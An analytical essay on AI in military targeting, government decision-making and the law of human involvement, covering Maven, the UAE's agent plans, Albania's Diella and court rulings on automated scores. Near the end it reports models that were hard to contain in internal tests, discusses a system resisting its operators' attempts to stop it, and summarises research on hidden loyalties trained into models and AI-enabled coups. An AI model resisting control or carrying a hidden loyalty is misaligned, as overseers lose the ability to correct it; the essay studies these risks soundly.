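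Accounts differ on whether the software checked for outdated intelligence. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag such intelligence, according to the same officials, who didn't know why. Palantir replied that detecting flaws in the underlying intelligence wasn't its responsibility and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old information, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". Both accounts may be true of different staff or different parts of the system.

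Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* rejects the early view that AI caused the attack. The error did originate with people, who kept the database and failed to update it even though they were under no time pressure. But the speed of targeting may still have contributed to the harm. A wrong entry does harm only when someone acts on it, and a faster process acts on more entries with less chance of finding the wrong ones.

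Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. They could help when people have no time to check the intelligence themselves, unless the functions rely on the same outdated database.

### What states have agreed

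Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus. According to the group's chair, whose summary is recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report includes requirements for human control and judgment to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of war, and for users to be able to understand the weapons' likely effects. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia said that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

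Before the review conference in Geneva that November, seven countries proposed opening negotiations on rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. At the conference, the United States instead proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Early on 21 November, delegates reached a compromise that gives states two years to work out possible rules and leaves open whether these will be binding. The text uses "develop" because some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so any state can block a stronger text.

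In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. In its own account, China referred more generally to keeping AI always under human control.

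None of these texts sets a minimum time for review. The artillery targeter who clicked "accept" was involved in each decision, so Bessent's wording would cover him. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not apply to Maven, since a person still approves each strike. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told KPBS that the commander remains responsible for making sure force is lawful. That gives commanders a reason to insist on enough time for review, if somebody investigates their mistakes and holds them to account.

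### Who sets the pace?

The Iran case supports the view that speed is often a choice. The United States decided when the war would begin, and fixed sites such as schools could be checked in advance. On the first day its forces worked from a long-standing target list, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which is a reason to strike quickly once the war has started, but not to skip checks in the weeks before. CSIS also reports that the pace eased after the first day, probably because Central Command was conserving missiles that cost around $3.5 million each. If so, commanders were willing to slow down to save ammunition.

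Military planners argue that rivals leave them no choice. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson traces Maven to the Pentagon's fear of a war with China and its wish to act before an opponent could think. American planners expect an enemy to jam the radio links to their drones in a war over Taiwan. A drone that loses contact must choose its own target or fail its mission, and no person could review that choice, however many reviewers were on staff.

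Rivalry can also push both sides into a speed that neither wants. Suppose two countries each decide whether to keep a slow human check. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one drops it, that country gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both drop it, each gets 2. Each country gains by dropping the check whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had kept it. Stock exchanges avoid this problem because a halt stops every trader at once. No authority can halt two armies at once, and each would struggle to verify that the other had kept its promise to go slowly.

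The payoffs depend on the faster side gaining something from its speed. In the United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, describes how both sides could lose. One country's AI estimates a 70% chance of attack and puts its forces on alert. The other country's AI treats the alert as a sign of attack and responds in kind, which seems to confirm the first estimate. Marwala calls the result a "flash war". If this danger is large enough, even a country that cares only about itself is better off keeping the check.

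Marwala proposes deliberate delays in diplomacy, strategic planning and nuclear command; limits on how far models may retrain without human oversight; and audit records for systems on drones and ships. Delay is practical when a decision can wait, such as before a planned attack on a fixed site. It would be useless against a missile seconds from impact, so the defender has to set limits beforehand on what the system may fire at. Audit records help investigators in both cases, but only after a strike.

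The argument about rivals is therefore strongest for incoming missiles and jammed drones, and weak for target lists that staff compile over years. Moving targets, such as mobile missile launchers, fall in between. A few minutes of checking may let a launcher escape, and a commander has to weigh that risk against the chance that the vehicle isn't a launcher. Maven can leave more time for checking by shortening the search, but only if the commander doesn't use the time saved to go after more targets.

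## What have governments handed over, and where does the law require a person to decide?

When a government says it uses AI, it may mean that staff draft documents with it, that ministers consult it, or that it decides cases by itself. Albania has given a system the title of minister. In most of these cases, a person still holds formal authority. Under American law, the main question is whether that person gave adequate reasons. European data-protection law can treat a system's score as the decision if the person who signs merely follows it.

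### Drafting

The US Department of Transportation writes binding rules on matters such as aircraft, cars and pipelines. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) discusses a ProPublica report that the department plans to draft these rules with Google's language model Gemini. Officials expected AI to do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel said that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to write a draft, and that the rules only had to be "good enough".

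The Secretary of Transportation, or the head of one of the department's agencies, still signs each final rule. But the first draft determines much of what the rule says, because an official who edits it doesn't see the options it left out. Staff feared that their job would shrink to proofreading. If software also sorted the public's comments on a rule, as Britain's Consult tool does, officials could issue the rule after reading very little of what went into it.

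Elected bodies can also enact laws drafted by AI. Schneier and Sanders (2025) report in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that the first law written entirely by AI was passed in Brazil in 2023. A councillor in Porto Alegre had ChatGPT write a bill about stolen water meters, and told his colleagues this only after they had passed it. The council kept formal authority, and the councillor kept much of the real authority because he knew what he wanted the bill to do. A department that wants many rules quickly and cares little about their quality keeps less control over what each one contains.

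The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and much federal purchasing, plans to automate a million hours of work. At 2,000 hours per employee, that is a year's work for 500 people. The total doesn't show how much authority would be handed over. Most of the hours might go to copying invoice numbers, which involves no authority, and only a few hundred to deciding which bidders qualify for a contract, which could involve a lot.

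### Recommending

In September 2026 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled an AI adviser for its ministers. Its 32 specialised assistants analyse policies and proposed laws, assess their likely effects and compare them with practice abroad, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). The adviser is meant to give ministers a final recommendation on each subject.

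Ministers keep the right to decide, and they may have their own advisers who disagree with the system. But the system will also monitor how ministries carry out the Cabinet's decisions. If ministers rely on it for both advice and monitoring, bad advice will be harder to notice, because the system that gave the advice will also report whether it worked.

Judges have begun to consult AI on their own initiative. Schneier and Sanders mention a Colombian judge who used it for a ruling in 2023 and an American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, who began using it in 2024 for second opinions on the ordinary meaning of words. They point out that a judge may have no duty to disclose this. Parties who don't know that a judge consulted a model can't object to the model's output. Newsom wrote about his use of AI, so the parties could criticise the method.

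### Deciding

The UAE has the most ambitious plan to let AI make decisions. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors and services would move to AI agents within two years. Agents carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. He wrote that AI "is no longer a tool", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, quotes him as saying that the agents would be used for "autonomous execution and decision-making".

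The government has since built much of the administration for the plan. Khaleej Times' *'UAE Government 4.0'* (2026) reports that in May the Cabinet chose the first services to convert and approved training for 80,000 employees. Each minister or agency head leads the team that introduces AI in their organization, according to Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations*. The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government* reports that more than 400 ministers and senior officials later attended a retreat where the government introduced early agents for public services.

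On 25 November the UAE Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. It also reviewed plans for Mira, an agent through which people will use government services from March 2027. By 27 November, seventeen companies and other partners had joined FedAI, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026).

The official wording has become more cautious. In April the target was autonomous decision-making. In August a senior official, Huda Al Hashimi, summed up the plan as "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The November strategy describes models "supported by" agentic AI, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). This may be a change of plan or just looser phrasing.

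Whether the UAE's target of using agentic AI for half of government operations is realistic depends partly on whether it includes services that AI only assists. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of a finance company in the UAE, told Computer Weekly (*UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*) that the country could reach 50% if such services count, especially simple ones in high volume. He thought that questions of trust and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

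The published targets don't separate decisions an official must approve from those an agent may make alone. Some are also hard to interpret. The government wants to improve the quality and accuracy of its work by 90%, but a process that is already right 80% of the time can't become 90% more accurate. If the target means 90% fewer errors, accuracy would rise from 80% to 98%.

It is much clearer who is responsible for the project than who is responsible for a single refusal. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees the plan, and the government will judge ministers partly by how fast they adopt it. Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, call the plan reckless. They object that speed of adoption is a measure for vendors and leaves out whether people are treated fairly. A minister judged partly on speed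 has a reason to drop a slow human check, even if nobody tells them to.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also describe how Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses' judgment with algorithms in deciding how much home care disabled people would get. Some people suddenly lost between 20% and 50% of their care, and courts later stopped both states from using the systems. In 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order against that state's system because the agency had in effect adopted a new rule without properly telling the public beforehand, as the procedure for making rules requires. The court therefore didn't need to decide whether a machine may set someone's hours of care.

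### An office in name

Albania's AI "minister", Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama said Diella would decide all public tenders and make them free of corruption, according to Dawn's *albania names ai generated minister to avoid corruption*.

The legal documents gave Diella a much smaller role. The president's decree appointing the cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry, according to the Albanian Government. DW notes that the decree's list of ministers did not include Diella, and that Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. Rama himself soon said that the government was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența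 artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*.

A year later, Diella still had no clear role in tenders. The head of the procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been written, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). In an undated statement on a government site (MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*), the economy minister gives the following autumn as the target for using AI in procurement.

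In November 2026 the government presented a new system of centralised purchasing, partly through a video message by the Diella avatar (24 Orë, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will manage a virtual file on each business so that bidders needn't gather the same papers every time (Albeu, *Rama on the new procurement model*). Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, for part of the procurement process. He said the process will be "manually auditable" by anyone with concerns (Albeu, *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*). Under these plans AI would draft, file and advise, which is far from having the power to award every contract.

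Who would be accountable for a bad contract award is still in dispute. ABC Color reports that nobody was named as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, which seems to contradict the decree. Both can be right, because someone can be responsible for running a virtual ministry without being liable for each contract. The opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

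Prosecutors have accused senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders in exchange for bribes. The agency's director was placed under house arrest. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella's platform for the alleged crimes. But Diella can't be more trustworthy than the people who can alter it, and they work for the agency under investigation.

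### Loomis and the COMPAS score

*State v. Loomis* was one of the first cases in which American courts distinguished between a program's advice and a judge's decision. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for his sentencing included a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. The program rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the score and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he couldn't check the score because the company kept its method secret.

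In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that a judge may consider the score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must warn judges that the scoring method is secret, that the score draws on data about groups, and that some studies have questioned whether it rates minority defendants as too risky.

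The rule concerns real authority, since it forbids a judge to let the score settle the matter. But the court was satisfied by the trial judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, which nobody could test. In the Utah and Wisconsin bail trials, the recommendation was decisive in about one case in 17, but the judges could presumably have listed other reasons for each of those decisions.

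Research on COMPAS gives judges little reason to let it decide. In *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica examined more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who were not charged with a new crime in the next two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same for both groups. Among defendants rated as riskier, about 63% of Black defendants and about 59% of white defendants reoffended.

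Both sets of figures were right. Several researchers, including Alexandra Chouldechova, soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally can't give them the same rates of false alarms and misses and also scores that mean the same thing. If a tool catches 60% of the people who will reoffend in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend, then it wrongly flags a larger share of the people who won't reoffend in the group with the higher reoffending rate.

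| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 30 | 18 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 20 | 12 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20 of 50, or 40% | 12 of 70, or 17% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet an innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more. If the tool's maker builds that choice into a secret formula, the judge who signs the sentence may not know that anyone made that choice.

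COMPAS was also not very accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, paid amateurs recruited online to make the same predictions from short descriptions of defendants. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. Small groups of the amateurs, deciding by majority vote, were right about 67% of the time, as was a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions.

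Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets, especially when the researchers stopped telling participants after each case whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, so the first experiment probably overstated how well they predict. COMPAS may therefore predict better than an unaided judge and still be wrong for a third of defendants.

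### When is a score itself the decision?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases that a law authorises, but requires safeguards. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, for example, people can ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

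An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having one body compute a score and another make the decision. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company, argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had decided. The German court that heard the dispute found that a low score led the bank to refuse in almost every case.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the party using the score "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that people would otherwise have no protection, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the company that calculated it wouldn't have to explain it, having made no decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority, but the company had much of the real authority through its score, and the court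 attached the legal duties to the scoring.

This comes closer to testing for real authority than *Loomis* does, because it looks at what happens to people with low scores rather than at what the decision-maker says about them. But a court that looks only at how often decisions match scores could mistake agreement for control. A bank officer who studied every file might still refuse nearly everyone with a low score because she agreed with it. The Wisconsin bail judge usually matched the algorithm even without seeing its recommendation. The court also didn't define "strongly", so a department whose staff overrule one score in ten can't be sure whether the ruling applies to it.

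A second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), dealt with secrecy. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Unlike in Loomis's case, a scoring company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a court or regulator, which then decides what the customer may see.

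### What counts as human involvement?

The GDPR's rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, an agency can't avoid the rule by having someone routinely sign off on automatic results without influencing them. The guidelines advise that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

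The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the idea in a 2023 case against Uber, which had cut off drivers whom its software suspected of fraud. Uber argued that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that, on the evidence Uber had provided, the human part in several dismissals was little more than symbolic. It was up to Uber to show that its staff had done more. Governments that rely on the GDPR's exceptions would face similar questions about their own reviewers, such as what they read, how long they took and whether they could overrule the software. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the same idea into statute by making "meaningful" human involvement the test.

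The EU's AI Act adds a duty to prepare reviewers for the job. This duty applies to "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who gets public benefits and many uses in policing, migration and the courts. Developers must build these systems so that reviewers can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), and override or stop them. An agency that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

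This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments passed in 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including those above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, people challenging a public decision in the EU have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

The AI Act requires that overseers be able to disagree with a system, but it can't make them judge independently. A trained benefits officer with a working override button could accept every recommendation without reading a file, and the system's design would still comply. The Act doesn't normally require a second person to confirm each result, but for some uses of biometric identification, such as matching a face to a list of suspects, two people must generally verify a match separately.

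The Act also doesn't cover military systems such as Maven. Systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment can fall outside the high-risk category, unless they profile people. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* says the Act treats public-sector decision tools as high-risk and notes that Albania is not yet bound by it. But the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include public procurement, so joining the EU would not by itself bring Diella's tenders under the oversight duty.

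### The duty to give reasons

When a US agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and explain the final rule. Courts can strike the rule down as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the explanation ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts the evidence.

The best-known case on this standard involved the Transportation Department itself. In 1981 one of its agencies dropped a requirement for cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts because it no longer believed the belts would save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency, which had never explained why it didn't simply require airbags. An agency's decision therefore needs sound reasons as well as the right official's signature.

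However, courts apply this test to what the agency writes, and language models write well. A detailed justification used to be decent evidence that somebody had thought the matter through, because experts took months to produce one. If Gemini can write one in 20 minutes, a court may find the reasons sound even though no official thought of or checked them.

Ascher expects some AI-written rules to fail in court because models invent facts and handle long documents badly, but this argument weakens as models improve. He also argues that an agency breaks the law if its officials merely rubber-stamp or proofread a model's output, since Congress gave the agency the duty to consider the evidence. This second argument, which he calls reasonable but untested, applies however good the models become. It has some support in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), in which a federal appeals court accepted the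 use of computer models on the condition that the agency, not the computer, remained responsible for the policy.

Older American cases on human assistants require officials to make decisions themselves but make it hard to check whether they did. The Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that an official who sets prices after a hearing must personally consider the evidence, though assistants may sift and analyse it for him. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the court said that judges should not question a cabinet secretary about how he reached his decision.

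Judges make exceptions when there is strong evidence of bad faith. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the government from adding a citizenship question to the census because the record showed that the official reason was contrived. Leaked remarks about "flooding the zone" with rules might similarly help a challenger. Without such evidence, challengers may not learn that an agency used AI, which is why Ascher wants them to press for disclosure.

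### The case for handing over more

Defenders of automation reply that these legal protections have drawbacks and that human discretion also harms people. One of their arguments is that a fixed system gives the same answer to two identical files, while a defendant's outcome in court may depend on whether the judge is lenient or strict. This consistency has value even when the answer is imperfect, because people can predict the result, although a single system also repeats its mistakes.

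Rama's main argument is about corruption. He calls Albania "a nation of cousins", where everyone knows someone, and says technology has no friends and accepts no coffee. MIR Online quotes Andi Hoxhaj, an anti-corruption expert at King's College London, as saying that Diella was worth exploring if it could help. Standard procedures leave an official fewer chances to favour a relative while scoring bids, but he can still write the tender so that only the relative's firm qualifies, before any system processes a bid.

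Schneier and Sanders add that the same technology can serve opposite policies. They describe an American health programme that pays companies to use AI to reject requests for treatment judged wasteful, and note that an agency could equally use AI to approve necessary treatment sooner. On this view, critics of the programme should object to the policy, and the law can focus on who set the tool's aim rather than on the tool itself.

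The strongest argument for fast decisions is that people are waiting for them. Suppose an office receives 1,000 requests for emergency payments a day, of which 800 are clearly valid, and its staff can examine 250. If a person must approve every request, the backlog grows by 750 a day. If software pays the 800 clear cases at once, staff can examine the other 200 the same day. A person still decides every refusal, and the people who are paid automatically have little reason to want a human decision. The office will lose some money to false claims that the software accepts, and whoever defines a "clear" case gains influence over all the other cases.

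Since 2017, Germany's general statute on administrative procedure has let an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgment. Tax offices can assess a simple return without an official reading it, but an official must handle it if the taxpayer fills in a field to request individual attention. The limit on discretion and judgment applies however accurate the system is. A benefits office could automatically calculate an amount from a payslip, but a person would still have to decide whether a family's hardship justifies an exception.

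## Who gains the control that officials lose?

When an official signs whatever a system recommends, control may pass to political leaders, the firm that built the system, the people who configure it, or the system itself. So far, most of that control has gone to people, such as the ministers and senior officials behind Robodebt. Writers disagree about whether some systems now also hold power that no person controls.

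### The case for the system as an actor

Lazar argues that something very likely has power over a person if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and is not effectively controlled by another agent. A program that only applies fixed rules does not meet these conditions, because the people who installed it hold the power. A system that learned its behaviour from data may meet them if it acts too fast and too widely for its makers and operators to control effectively. Lazar thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clearly have power over their users. He adds that a system can have power without being conscious or morally responsible.

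The condition about control is the hardest to meet. A chatbot's maker may not foresee a particular answer, but it can retrain or withdraw the model. Whether that is effective control depends on how soon the maker notices a problem and how many people the model has reached by then. Wiener raised the same difficulty about switching a machine off.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use a looser test, under which something is an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and can't easily bypass or override it. The test concerns how something functions and doesn't require it to be a person. People came to treat companies and states as actors because this was practical, not because they thought companies had minds. A market doesn't qualify, since it emerges from many people's choices and has no identifiable source of decisions.

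In this framework, people, states, enterprises and AI can each hold five kinds of power:

- **Economic:** allocating or withholding money, labour and other resources
- **Epistemic:** controlling data and what counts as fact
- **Narrative:** shaping how people interpret the facts
- **Authoritative:** giving orders that people accept as legitimate
- **Physical:** using force or controlling movement

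Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues see AI's power as mainly epistemic and narrative, and argue that epistemic power strengthens the other kinds. In these terms, Maven's software has a good deal of epistemic power over which sites officers consider, while the armed forces keep the physical power to strike them.

The framework also treats AI's legitimacy as borrowed from the people and institutions that rely on it. A system can't explain a mistake, apologise and promise reform as a minister can, so one public failure may destroy trust in it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give the example of 2020, when the British government cancelled school exams and had an algorithm assign grades. The algorithm marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools on the basis of past results, and after a public outcry the government went back to teachers' assessments.

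This example weakens the claim that the algorithm was an actor. Ministers dropped it within days of publishing the results, so they could override it, even though pupils couldn't. The test's outcome depends on whose position one takes. A driver can't overrule a traffic light, but to the city's engineers it is a piece of equipment. Similarly, a system that claimants have to obey may still be a tool of the department that runs it.

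### People governing people

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models with libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which condense what many people know into a form that others can use. They reject the idea that these models are becoming agents. In their view, AI reorganises relations among people, and the useful question is who gains and who loses from the way it simplifies the world.

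A technology can shift power without acting on its own, as grain grading did in Chicago. The historian William Cronon describes in *Nature's Metropolis* (1991) how nineteenth-century traders sorted grain into standard grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect it themselves. The grades were crude, and owners of grain elevators, the warehouses that stored the crop, could mix good grain with worse until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how, because the system looked technical. The grades changed who made money because the elevator owners used them to profit.

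In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also treat AI as a tool that people can and should control. They accept that it may transform the economy as electricity did, but expect this to take decades because organisations change slowly. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. For example, an AI system that forecasts very well still can't spend a ministry's budget unless people give it access.

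"AI as Normal Technology" also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The best bots have since matched professional forecasters, and if they become clearly better, the prediction will be wrong. The paper's argument about power could still hold, because a forecast has no effect until somebody acts on it.

That argument has a different weakness. It relies on people continuing to choose what a system may do, but one choice can cover many later decisions. Once a government lets AI agents handle a whole service, no person decides any of the refusals that follow.

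### How to tell an actor from a tool

Both sides can describe most current cases equally well. If software refuses a claim that no person examined, one side can say the software made the decision and the other that the department did, while agreeing on what happened. But they should expect different results when people try to change what the software does.

| Observation | Who probably has real authority |
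|---|---|
| Decisions change when a minister changes the policy | Political leaders |
| Decisions change when staff alter a setting, though the policy stays the same | The people who configure the system |
| Decisions change when the supplier delivers a new model, though policy and settings stay the same | The firm |
| The system keeps pursuing a result after its developer and operator have both tried to stop it | The system |

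More than one row may apply to the same system. The last row needs care, because a department may keep a system it dislikes for ordinary reasons. Its staff may have forgotten how to work without it, or the contract may make leaving expensive. If the contract is the reason, the supplier has gained control, not the system.

An agent that works around its restrictions and continues when people intervene would be better evidence of an independent actor. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI each hold unreleased models that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. That supports Lazar's view that some systems may escape effective control. But the companies still decide whether to release these models, so they retain some important control. The government systems with the best-documented failures were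 easier to stop. Robodebt, the British grading algorithm and the Arkansas care formula all ended after ministers or judges intervened.

### The people who set the numbers

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) studied how computers changed decisions on Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Officials once judged each file themselves. Later they entered facts on a screen, and eventually computers issued most decisions without an official handling the case. Discretion moved to the people who designed the systems, because they had to turn legal rules into code and decide what vague terms meant.

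The threshold at which a system refuses claims can contain a moral judgment. A system might estimate the probability p that a claim is false. If paying a false claim does harm F and refusing a valid one does harm V, refusal does less harm on average when pF > (1 − p)V, which is the same as p > V/(F + V). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the system should refuse claims that are more than 50% likely to be false. If refusing a valid claim is four times as bad as paying a false one, the threshold rises to 80%. A claim with a 60% chance of being false is refused at the 50% threshold but paid at the 80% threshold.

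A benefits officer could weigh these harms differently for a single man with savings and a family with no food. The person who configures the system chooses one ratio for everybody, perhaps without noticing that this is a moral choice. Standing instructions to a language model can have the same effect. A line telling the model to be strict about missing documents could change thousands of decisions.

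The person who writes such a line may be a civil servant, a consultant or an engineer at the supplier. A minister who sets the ratio herself takes control from her officers. If she approves a contractor's settings without understanding them, much of the real authority passes to the contractor, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. A department can write down and publish its settings, unlike the habits of a thousand officers. That openness is lost if the settings are secret, as happened with the COMPAS score.

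### Leaders and the staff who can refuse

A political leader depends on staff to carry out orders, and staff can refuse. In October 1973, US President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The public reaction was so strong that the administration appointed a new special prosecutor within two weeks.

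Refusal can also stop an order outright. On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The commander of the army's special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the building and that he did not do it. Yoon denied giving the order. Within hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law.

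Leaks also become less likely when a plan needs fewer people. If a plan needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 1 in 23,000 (0.99 to the power of 1,000). If software replaces all but 20 of them, the chance rises to 82%. Real officials don't act independently, because frightened people wait to see what their colleagues do. A large staff therefore offers less protection than this calculation suggests, but usually more than a small one.

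*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone might train a hidden loyalty into a model that a government later relies on. Or a few people might get exclusive access to systems that outperform the best experts at military planning, weapons development or hacking. The first mainly helps heads of government, while the other two could equally help people inside an AI company.

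Their paper analyses what could happen and doesn't measure how likely it is. Its scenarios also assume AI that can replace far more military and official work than current systems do. But a smaller version of the problem can arise earlier. A tax office that automates its choice of whom to audit no longer has an inspector who might object when a minister wants the government's critics audited.

The public doesn't always benefit when staff refuse to carry out orders. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences after the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry. Software that issued the licences automatically would have protected the couples' rights. Officials can also obstruct lawful policies that voters chose. Replacing staff with software removes these refusals along with the ones that stop abuses, so whether the public benefits depends on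 which orders a leader is likely to give.

Leaders may also gain less control than they hope, because they rely on subordinates for information. In *Juking the Stats?*, Wallace (2016) compared reported economic growth in Chinese provinces with growth in electricity use, which attracts less political attention. The gap widened in years when provincial leaders changed, as one would expect if officials inflated the figures that mattered to their careers. If Beijing used AI to read provincial reports, officials could learn to write reports that the AI rates highly.

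### Would a model refuse?

Developers can train a model to refuse illegitimate orders. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed. Claude should refuse to help with such a seizure, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold that person to account, and whether the action is open or secret.

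Anthropic's constitution covers the models the company offers to the general public, and says that some models trained for specialised uses don't fully fit it. Governments are among the most likely buyers of specialised models, so the published rules may not describe the models whose refusals matter most.

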